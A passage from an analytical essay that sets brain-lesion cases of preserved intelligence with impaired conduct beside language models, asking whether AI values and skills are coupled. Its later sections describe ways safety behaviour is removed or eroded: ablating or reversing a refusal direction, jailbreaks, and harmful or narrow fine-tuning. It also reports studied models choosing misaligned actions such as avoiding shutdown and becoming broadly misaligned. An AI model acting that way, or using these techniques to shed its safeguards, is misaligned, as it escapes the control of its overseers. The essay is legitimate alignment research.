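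Both seemed to recover well and grew up in stable homes with siblings who behaved normally. But the woman became a chronic liar who stole and attacked people. The man ran up large debts, committed clumsy thefts and sometimes assaulted others. Neither showed guilt. They scored normally on tests of general knowledge, verbal reasoning, memory and schoolwork, although both did badly on a planning puzzle.

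Unlike adult-onset patients, these two also reasoned poorly about moral questions. They treated dilemmas mainly as a matter of avoiding punishment, which is typical of 10-year-olds. They also behaved worse than adult-onset patients. The same research group had studied more than 25 people with adult-onset prefrontal damage, who generally didn't steal or turn violent.

*Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* (Boes, Grafft and colleagues, 2011) describes B.W., a boy whose left vmPFC developed abnormally before birth. At 11 he had a verbal IQ of 94 and a nonverbal IQ of 116. He stole, set fires and manipulated the staff of a psychiatric ward. A day after his father restrained him, he crept up on his father and hit him on the head with a wrench. On a screening test for psychopathic traits, he scored higher than 99.8% of children.

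When B.W. considered moral dilemmas, he also focused mainly on avoiding bad consequences for himself. He did have some moral knowledge, though it was immature. On a simpler test he correctly judged, as his siblings did, that hurting people is worse than breaking a convention. He gave pain as a reason not to punch someone, but he said he shouldn't break a playground swing because he might get detention.

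The malformation may not fully explain B.W.'s conduct. He had epilepsy and had taken several drugs, and surgeons later found abnormal cells in and around his left amygdala. Still, Boes and colleagues point to two adults who acquired damage of similar size and location, and whose behavior in daily life changed little or not at all.

In a 2014 study, Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues compared early and late damage more directly. They gave simple moral scenarios to a rare group of people with vmPFC damage from childhood, to people with adult-onset damage, and to people with psychopathy. The early-damage group and the people with psychopathy were unusually willing to approve of breaking moral rules for personal gain, but the adult-onset group rejected such actions as often as anyone else. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral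 competency* presents the results as evidence that people need this region to acquire moral faculties.

Adults with vmPFC damage may keep their moral knowledge because they learned the rules before the injury and stored them elsewhere in the brain. A child with the same damage has to learn the rules without a region that helps people learn from reward and punishment. Boes and colleagues add that distant areas may need signals from the vmPFC to develop normally, so early damage there could affect much of the brain.

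The early cases show that a child can learn vocabulary, arithmetic and verbal reasoning at a normal rate while largely failing to develop concern for others. They don't show what happens when a person loses values already learned alongside those skills, so the adult cases are the better comparison for that question.

### Lesions linked to crime

Damage outside the vmPFC can also have this effect. De Oliveira-Souza and colleagues cite reports of acquired sociopathy after damage to the temporal lobes, thalamus, hypothalamus or brainstem. Other patients have lost large parts of both frontal lobes and behaved normally.

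Researchers use lesion network mapping to look for what such scattered injuries have in common. They trace each patient's lesion onto a standard brain, then use scans of 1,000 healthy people to find which other regions are normally active at the same time as the damaged spot. Lesions in different places may turn out to be linked to the same regions.

Darby and colleagues applied this method in 2018 to 17 people whose criminal behavior began after a brain lesion. They found a common network that other researchers had linked to moral decisions. But *The origins of evil* (Dugré and Potvin, 2022) found much less overlap among the same 17 lesions when it replaced the scans of healthy people at rest with 143 studies of antisocial people doing tasks. No region appeared in the networks of more than 5 lesions, and the lesions fell into four groups.

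The largest study so far is Miller, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression finds two distinct network injury patterns*. It covers 61 people who became aggressive or irritable after a lesion. Their lesions formed two clusters, with 14 connected to the anterior cingulate cortex and 47 to the vmPFC. Thirty of the patients had reportedly committed crimes, and 25 of them were in the vmPFC cluster.

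That sounds like strong evidence linking crime to one network, but 47 of all 61 patients were in the same cluster. If crime had nothing to do with the clusters, we would expect

30 × 47/61 ≈ 23

of the criminal cases to be there anyway. An excess of two could easily be chance. (The crime rate was 53% in the vmPFC cluster and 36% in the other, where it rests on only five people.) The study isn't a fresh test of the 2018 result either, because 29 of its patients came from the earlier research on crime.

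Miller and colleagues found that the vmPFC network differed from the networks of 716 lesions that caused other symptoms. But it resembled the networks of lesions that cause confabulation, in which patients sincerely report false memories. Even if damage to the vmPFC network leads to crime, the network evidently has other functions.

In *How does morality work in the brain?*, Pascual, Rodrigues and Gallardo-Pujol (2013) reviewed the regions that brain imaging studies had linked to moral judgment and found none that was used only for morality. Those regions are also involved in emotion, attention and understanding other people's intentions. Moral conduct therefore seems to depend heavily on brain regions that also support other abilities, even though damage to some of them can leave IQ scores unchanged.

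### Psychopathy and IQ

People with psychopathy have callous and antisocial traits without an obvious brain injury, so they offer a separate test of whether conduct and intelligence go together. Later measurements don't support the view of Hervey Cleckley, the psychiatrist who wrote the first formal criteria for psychopathy, that psychopaths are usually cleverer than average. *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample* reports that intelligence is generally only weakly associated with scores on the standard psychopathy checklist. It adds that overall scores may hide differences, because some psychopathic traits could go with higher intelligence and others with lower.

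*Psychopathy and Decision-Making* measured three such traits separately in about 60 offenders. Their correlations with scores on a short reasoning test were 0.13 for egocentricity, 0.19 for callousness and 0.12 for antisocial behavior. None of these is distinguishable from zero in a sample of that size. Even if the true correlation for callousness were 0.19, callousness and reasoning scores would share less than 4% of their variation.

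A weak correlation between callousness and reasoning ability means that the two vary largely independently across people. They could still depend on the same parts of the brain, because a correlation across people doesn't establish how the brain produces either trait. The weak correlation is still evidence against the idea that intelligence reliably makes people good.

The same offenders also played a gambling game. Those who scored higher on the antisocial factor made riskier choices, with a correlation of −0.35 between that factor and good play. Scores on the reasoning test were unrelated to play. So their antisocial traits did go with weaker decision-making, but the reasoning test didn't detect it.

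### What an IQ test can miss

EVR's life raises the same problem. He lost his savings and could barely choose a restaurant, whereas losing only his concern for others should have made him better at pursuing his own interests. The early-damage patients also served their own interests badly. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players choose cards from four decks, two of which offer large wins but even larger losses. Most healthy people learn to avoid those two decks, but Anderson's two patients and B.W. did not.

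Perhaps EVR did lose an important capability that intelligence tests don't measure, just as multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage to a language model. The problems on an IQ test are clear, with right answers and short time limits. Test-takers don't have to decide which problems are worth solving or when to stop comparing options. *Intelligence and Moral Development* (Fair and Fasko, 2025) discusses a narrow definition of intelligence, as whatever the tests measure, and a broader one that includes thinking rationally and using resources well. EVR kept his intelligence only under the narrow definition.

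Messimeris and colleagues review a theory that would explain why both kinds of decision fail together. In this theory, the vmPFC values every option on a common scale, whether the option is a snack, a sum of money or a friend's approval. Damage to the vmPFC should then disrupt both selfish and unselfish choices. Good conduct would therefore be entangled with practical competence, though not with the skills that IQ tests measure.

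The evidence on economic decisions is mixed. Patients with vmPFC damage consistently have trouble updating what they have learned about rewards. Their preferences also tend to be less stable, but the effect is small and doesn't appear in every study. Some studies find that these patients are more impatient or take more risks, while others find no difference. Most patients can still make ordinary choices readily, so EVR's hours of indecision are probably not typical.

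Patients also rarely have an IQ score from before the injury, so "preserved" intelligence often means only that they still score in the normal range. An IQ of 106 is normal for the population but would be a large drop for someone who used to score 120.

### Which patients get into the record

De Oliveira-Souza and colleagues searched the literature up to 2018 and found only 85 well-documented cases of acquired sociopathy. Doctors are more likely to publish a case in which conduct deteriorates but intellect survives than one in which both decline. The survey also excluded patients with dementia or intellectual disability, which was reasonable for comparing the effects of injuries to the two sides of the brain in men and women. But we can't use these cases to estimate how often intelligence survives, because patients who lost it would have been excluded.

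Testing can select patients in the same way. *Cognitive reserve and cognitive performance of patients with focal frontal lesions* found that frontal patients scored lower than healthy people on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The true gap is probably larger, because the researchers had to leave out 78 patients. Of these, 60 had few or no scores because they couldn't cope with the tests, and most of those 60 had very large lesions.

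Suppose that 100 people behave badly after frontal damage and that 80 of them also lose intelligence. If doctors publish only the other 20 cases, readers will see 20 clean dissociations and may conclude that conduct and intelligence are separate, even though most of the injuries harmed both. Lesions follow the path of an accident, a tumor or a blood vessel, and these paths don't follow the boundaries between functions.

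However, selective reporting doesn't change whether a given patient's intellect was intact. If even one of the 20 cases is sound, brain damage can impair conduct while sparing tested intelligence. Selective reporting does matter for estimating how often this happens and how fully intelligence is spared.

Group studies of patients are less open to this objection. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* (Williams, Wood and colleagues, 2020) describes a study of 89 people with traumatic brain injuries. About 61% had low emotional empathy, compared with 31% of similar healthy people. The patients' empathy was not significantly correlated with their verbal ability, mental flexibility or planning. In a sample of 89, a correlation below about 0.2 would not have been significant, so a weak link is still possible. Empathy is also only one part of good conduct.

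### Looking for the reverse case

All these patients show only a single dissociation, impaired conduct with preserved intelligence, so good conduct might simply be more fragile than the abilities that IQ tests measure. The reverse case would be a patient whose intelligence fell sharply while their conduct stayed good.

One candidate for the reverse pattern is GC, an eight-year-old girl with damage to nearly all of both frontal lobes. *Early bilateral and massive compromise of the frontal lobes* reports that her planning and abstract reasoning were impaired while her social and emotional functions were considerably preserved. But de Oliveira-Souza and colleagues include her among their 85 cases of acquired sociopathy. Because these classifications conflict, her case can't settle whether the reverse pattern occurs.

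Patients with damage to the hippocampus, which is essential for memory, come closer in one respect. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) gave such patients dilemmas like those Koenigs and colleagues used. The patients approved of sacrificing one person to save others less often than healthy people did, and their skin responses showed more emotional arousal. Damage to the two regions therefore pushes moral judgment in opposite directions. But this contrast is between two styles of moral judgment, so it doesn't show that conduct can survive a general loss of intelligence.

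Many people with intellectual disabilities are honest and kind, so good conduct doesn't require a high IQ. But most of them have had the disability since birth or early childhood, and their brains developed with it. Dementia allows a comparison of the same person before and after the damage. *Criminal behavior in frontotemporal dementia and Alzheimerʼs disease* examines crime in two diseases that start differently. Alzheimer's disease usually begins with memory loss, while one common form of frontotemporal dementia begins with changes in behavior. If people with Alzheimer's stayed considerate long after their reasoning had failed, that would complete a double dissociation between intelligence and conduct. Both diseases spread, though, so any such pattern might be temporary. For now, there is much less evidence that conduct can survive the loss of intelligence than there is for the reverse,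 which is seen in patients like EVR.

### From brains to artificial networks

EVR had learned values and skills together for decades, yet an operation damaged his conduct without visibly affecting his test scores. Learning two abilities together therefore doesn't guarantee that damage to one will impair the other. This counts against the strongest form of the coupling claim, at least for the skills that IQ tests measure. It is weaker evidence against the more modest claim that good conduct shares machinery with practical judgment, because EVR's practical judgment failed too.

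Patients whose brain damage began in adulthood also resemble OLMo-3 after Reblitz-Richardson ablated its refusal direction, because both retain knowledge of right and wrong that no longer influences their behavior. But the resemblance could be superficial, because brains and transformers differ in ways that affect separability.

The brain's distinct regions are a product of evolution and exist before any learning begins. The vmPFC has its own connections to the systems that produce bodily emotion, and every healthy infant has one. Values and skills might be separable in people because they develop in partly different tissue. A transformer starts with near-identical layers and random weights, so any division between its values and its skills has to come from training. We can't infer from the human cases whether training will produce one.

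A lesion is also a much cruder intervention than directional ablation. It destroys every cell in an area and often cuts fibers that only pass through. If a skill survives, either it didn't need that tissue or other tissue must have taken over. A skill that survives directional ablation, however, might still depend on the same layers and even the same neurons as the behavior that was removed.

In the 17 cases that Dugré and Potvin studied, antisocial behavior appeared on average nine years after the lesion. In that time the brain can reorganize, and the person may lose a job, a marriage and most of their friends. Some of the bad conduct may result from these changes rather than from the missing tissue. By contrast, a researcher who ablates a direction in a language model can test the model immediately, with all its other weights unchanged, and then restore the direction.

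## Whether easy removal refutes the coupling of values and competence

EVR's case counts against only the strongest form of the coupling claim. Language models seem to offer a more direct refutation, since people often remove refusal from them and the models go on working. Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. If training values and competence together couples them, then removing the values from a model trained that way will cost it competence.
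2. Researchers have removed values from language models at little cost to competence.
3. Those models learned their values and their competence together.

If all three premises are true, training values and competence together doesn't couple them. Anyone who wants to keep the coupling claim has to reject at least one premise, and all three are open to doubt.

The first premise came up in an online forum exchange about whether alignment generalizes further than capabilities. One writer said it doesn't, because jailbroken models don't become useless. Another replied that the claim was only that learning what people value is easier than getting things done in the world, which implies nothing about what a model loses when someone jailbreaks it.

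That reply is fair, because how easily a model learns something has no obvious bearing on what else breaks when you remove it. Pope and Millidge were also arguing about learning, so the first premise doesn't describe their view, though it does fit that of Aydin and colleagues, who expect early training to make values harder to separate from skills.

The first writer also raised an objection that is harder to answer. Like Soares, this writer distinguished knowing what people value from wanting it. The defender replied that training data shapes what a model aims for as well as what it knows.

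### Whether anyone has removed a value

The second premise is roughly right, at least for refusal, since removing it causes little loss on the usual benchmarks. The main exceptions are TruthfulQA and hard reasoning problems. Work on jailbreaks suggests that the loss may also shrink as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* tested 28 jailbreaks on five benchmarks, using Claude models from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Haiku lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, but stronger models lost less, and the most advanced jailbreaks caused almost no loss. However, Haiku's loss may come from the convoluted jailbreak prompts rather than from any link between refusal and skill.

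It is less clear whether refusal is a value at all. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* treats refusal as a very good test of whether models naturally absorb human values from their training data. If they do, a rule against helping people cause obvious, serious harm should be among the easiest to absorb, because it is simple, it appears everywhere in human writing, and companies have reinforced it for years. Yet new jailbreaks keep getting past it. The essay calls this inner misalignment, which means that a trained system pursues something other than what its training was meant to instill.

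Refusing harmful requests is only a small part of caring about harm. Someone who cares whether people get hurt will mention a loose stair without being asked. Models can also have refusal or this broader concern without the other, as did the misaligned models that Rao and colleagues trained. Removing refusal may therefore leave most of a model's values, whatever they are, unchanged.

This defense of coupling is weak on its own. Emergent misalignment changes a model's broad conduct, which is a much better candidate for a value than refusal is, and in several models this change came with little measured loss of capability.

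### Whether the models learned both together

The third premise is the weakest. Developers mostly teach refusal late in training, so removing it tests only what happens when a model loses something it learned late. The models that became misaligned after training on bad advice had also learned most of their good conduct late, although the characters they could adopt probably came from pretraining.

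Teaching a model two things at the same time may not be enough to couple them. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* points out that general capabilities usually lower the training loss, while alignment mostly doesn't. A model needs to know anatomy to predict surgical textbooks, whether or not it cares about patients. So even if a developer mixes medical ethics into the same batches of text, training doesn't particularly push the model to make its knowledge of anatomy depend on the ethics.

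Defenders of coupling can answer that some skills already include a concern for people. If a model learned engineering from writers who treat a bridge that might fall as a bad bridge, its idea of good engineering would include a concern for safety, and removing that concern would damage the engineering. However, an engineer working for a bad cause also needs bridges that stand up. The skill requires only that the bridge doesn't fall, and a model could keep that requirement while losing any concern for the people under it.

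### Three things that coupling could mean

"Coupled" can describe at least three properties, and a model could have any of them without the others:

- **Persistence:** the values survive as the model goes on training.
- **Reach:** the values extend to new situations as far as the model's skills do.
- **Resistance:** the values survive a deliberate attempt to remove them, or can't be removed without a loss of skill.

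Removal experiments directly test only resistance. *Alignment Pretraining* has results on all three, and they differ. The study trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For one model, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents about AIs that behave well when the stakes are high. Every model then chose between two actions in thousands of scenarios, where one action was misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding a shutdown.

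The documents covered only some of the scenarios, but the share of misaligned choices also fell on the others, from 40% to 6%, which is evidence that the effect generalizes. The difference persisted after both models received the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the extra documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Training on another 728 million tokens of Python and multiple-choice questions didn't return the models to how they behaved before post-training. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, every one became broadly misaligned, and the good documents didn't consistently protect against this.

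This result helps the forum defender because the added text changed what the models chose, and merely learning more facts about AI would have given them no reason to choose differently. But its reach is limited, because the new scenarios came from different books but had the same format and similar themes, and picking one of two answers is very different from acting. The persistence also wasn't specific to good values, since models that chose badly mostly stayed that way.

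Easy removal does bear indirectly on reach, which Byrnes thinks depends on whether an AI's motives are robust. If an AI's conduct depends on one signal, any situation that doesn't trigger the signal has the same effect as ablating it. This is probably why Llama-3.1 8B answered most harmful requests in Yoruba, even though nobody had edited the model.

### Shared knowledge serves bad aims too

Suppose that good conduct does draw on the same knowledge as skill. Defenders of coupling might take comfort in that, but a simple example shows why they shouldn't take much. Imagine a model that scores each action it could take as

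score = usefulness − k × harm

and takes the action with the highest score. Estimating harm requires a great deal of knowledge about people, chemistry and so on. The number k is just a number.

| Action | Usefulness | Harm | Score if k = 1 | Score if k = 0 | Score if k = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| C | 2 | 9 | −7 | 2 | 11 |

With k at 1, the model picks A, the least harmful action. Setting k to zero makes it indifferent to harm, so it picks B. Reversing the sign of k makes it pick C, which is nearly useless and does the most damage. The model's estimates of harm are equally good in all three cases, and it relies on them as much to pick C as to pick A.

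Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, built a small artificial world that makes this overlap easy to see. Small models learned which drugs cause which outcomes. Asking what a drug does was always allowed, even if the answer was heart failure, because a patient might need to know, but asking which drug causes heart failure counted as harmful. When the researchers deleted every sentence that went from a bad outcome to its cause, the models could still work out the answers to the harmful questions from the remaining text. After harmless fine-tuning, they gave those answers 43.2% of the time.

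Deleting every mention of a bad outcome from the training text brought that rate close to zero. It also cut accuracy on ordinary questions from 73.5% to 53.9%, though some of that drop may come from having less text to learn from. In this world, then, dangerous knowledge is entangled with useful knowledge. That knowledge would help a doctor and a poisoner equally, and having it doesn't make the model any more likely to use it to help people.

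The coupling side's best reply is that k needn't be a single number. If concern about harm entered the model's reasoning at thousands of points, and each point also served other functions, nobody could reverse it with one edit. Early training might produce this arrangement. But finding that values and skills share knowledge doesn't establish that the network uses the knowledge this way.

### Ordinary training can move the control

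A small control over conduct can be dangerous even when no one attacks it. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, show that refusal can disappear without an attacker. They made six copies of a partly trained model with one billion parameters and trained each on 500 million more tokens, about 1% of its pretraining so far, from a different source. One source was ordinary web text, and another was safety text containing harmful scenarios, unsafe drafts and criticism of those drafts. All six copies then went through the same fine-tuning, which included refusal training, and scored within about a point of one another on refusal and skill.

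Then the researchers trained the web-text and safety-text copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but the web-text copy's refusal rate fell by 16.9 percentage points and the safety-text copy's by 6.1. Preference tuning for helpfulness caused larger drops of 32.2 and 24.0 points, respectively. Neither kind of training had anything to do with harm. Lu and colleagues measured only refusals, so they can't say whether a single direction moved, but arithmetic training can evidently weaken refusal without targeting it.

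This result partly supports the timing view, because the text a model was trained on before fine-tuning affected how much refusal it kept. But safety text protected refusal better when it came later, the opposite of what an advocate of early values would want. When two copies were trained on the same web and safety text in different orders, fine-tuning reduced refusal by an average of about 21 points if the safety text came last and 36 points if it came first. The protection almost disappeared when safety text made up only about 0.01% of pretraining. The protected behavior also looks more like a habit than a value, because the model refused more harmless requests too, and a separate classifier found at most a weak reduction in harmful output.

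Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, got a result more favorable to early training, though they tested music rather than safety. They split a fixed amount of text about music between pretraining and post-training, and then trained the small models on chemistry. Moving music text into pretraining made the models worse at music before the chemistry training, but after it they kept more of what they had learned about music. The best split put some of the music text in each stage. One difference is that Feng and colleagues mixed the music text through pretraining, while Lu and colleagues put the safety text in one block and could then train on another block after it.

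Developers can also lower the learning rate. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o on insecure code at 3% of the usual rate, they avoided 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the coding task. This answers the worry that any narrow training will upset a model's values well, but it depends on developers noticing the problem, and a model can pass the obvious tests while the problem remains. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behavior. It gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions, but when the prompt began with a coding instruction, a substantial share of its answers to two of them were still misaligned.

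### What each arrangement should show

Besides removing a model's safety behavior, researchers can try to reverse it by pushing the control past zero, as in the k = −1 case, or train the model further and observe the effects. The table compares three arrangements that people often confuse. Its entries are inferences from how each arrangement would work.

| | Late-trained refusal | Jointly trained value | Small control over shared machinery |
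|---|---|---|---|
| **Removal** | Refusals stop, and other conduct and skills stay much the same | Skills fall with the value, even after a careful edit | Conduct changes in many fields, and skills stay |
| **Reversal** | The model agrees to everything but doesn't go looking for harm to do | No small edit produces a competent villain | The model becomes competently bad in many fields |
| **Further training** | Unrelated tasks wear refusal away | The value shifts slowly, and skills shift with it | Little happens until training moves the control, and then conduct changes broadly |

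Researchers can't distinguish late-trained refusal from a small control if they only remove something and then check a math score. They can distinguish them much better by reversing it instead. Pushing against a refusal direction mostly makes a model comply, whereas Nadaf's injected persona signal made an ordinary chat model broadly misaligned but still coherent, which looks like the right-hand column.

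The middle column, which covers jointly trained values, has the least support so far. The closest case is Llama-3.1 8B, which got noticeably worse at moral questions when Reblitz-Richardson removed its refusal direction. But moral judgment is very close to what the edit targeted, and removing a jointly trained value should also damage some less related skill. Hardly anyone has tried removal on a model that learned its values jointly with its skills, so the lack of clear examples is weak evidence that such values can't exist.

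### The decisive experiment

To test the coupling claim properly, researchers would need models that differ only in when they learned their values. One model would see text that teaches values throughout pretraining, another only in the last tenth of pretraining, and a third only in post-training. All three would see the same number of tokens of this text, and the same ordinary text in the same order.

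Existing studies don't fully separate the effect of when safety material is introduced from the effect of how much is used. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) started safety material at the beginning of pretraining, after 20%, after 60% or never. They acknowledge that the models that started earlier also saw more of it, although more wasn't consistently better. With ordinary text generation, a start after 20% held up best after later math training. *Alignment Pretraining* has a similar problem. Adding good documents throughout training led to 13.2% misaligned choices after post-training, and adding them only at the very end led to 15.2%, but the first approach used roughly ten times as many documents. The small difference, despite far fewer documents, is some evidence against the view that starting early matters.

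The values in such an experiment should be broad, such as honesty about bad news, and should show up in tasks where nobody asks for anything harmful. At the same stage, each model should also learn an arbitrary rule, such as always giving temperatures in Celsius. If the early Celsius rule were as hard to remove as early honesty, the result would be about early training in general and would have little to do with values.

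*Beyond Shallow Alignment* left out methods in which a model generates its own training data, because its models would no longer have been learning from the same material. That is sensible for a first experiment, but companies rely on such methods. The models should also behave alike before any intervention, since a model that starts out more honest has more honesty to lose. Lu and colleagues accounted for this by measuring erosion, the rate of good conduct before an intervention minus the rate after it. In their preference-tuning test, erosion was 32.2 points without safety text and 24.0 with it, so the safety text reduced erosion by 8.2 points.

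Every model would then undergo the same removal, reversal, further harmless training and narrow bad training, with random edits as a control. The most important comparison is how much skill each model loses for a given loss of good conduct. Suppose that cutting honesty by 80% lowers the late-trained model's score on a wide set of tests by 2 points. If the same cut lowers the early-trained model's score by 12 points, early training has tied honesty to skill. If the early-trained model also loses 2 points but the cut takes five edits instead of one, early training has only added backups for honesty.

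That comparison requires researchers to keep trying until the removal works. Agnihotri and colleagues made only one attempt per model to remove refusal from safety-pretrained models, and their method may be flawed. According to their description, they first subtracted the average activation for harmful prompts from the harmful set and the average for harmless prompts from the harmless set. This makes both averages zero, which erases the difference that the usual method uses to find a refusal direction and leaves whatever varies most among prompts of the same kind. The edit did reduce refusals in several models, and the code may differ from the description. But a model that kept refusing may have done so because the edit missed the refusal direction.

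Early safety training could make values easier to remove. Sam and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier could tell safe text from harmful text more accurately in models that started safety material earlier. This clearer separation helps a model recognize harm, but it might also give an attacker a clearer direction to remove. *Beyond Safe Data* tested a harsher attack, harmful fine-tuning, on models that had learned throughout pretraining to stop regularly and judge whether the text so far was safe. The fine-tuning erased this habit more slowly than in models that had learned it only in post-training. This advantage depended on the developer controlling the fine-tuning and the prompt format. Without that control, the early-trained model's rate of harmful answers rose from 7.0% to 79.5%.

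The capability tests should include the skills most likely to suffer, those involving people, such as giving advice, playing different characters and working out what someone actually wants. The tests of conduct should include prompts that resemble the original training data, or they could miss a disposition, as happened with GPT-4o.

These tests are feasible. Each of the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a data-center chip, so three versions with three random seeds each would take about 180,000 hours. Models of that size would be good enough to test persistence and resistance. Reach is harder to test because the dispute between Soares and Pope is about systems that keep learning and finding new options for themselves, and a model this small would run out of useful things to discover long before that process tested its values.
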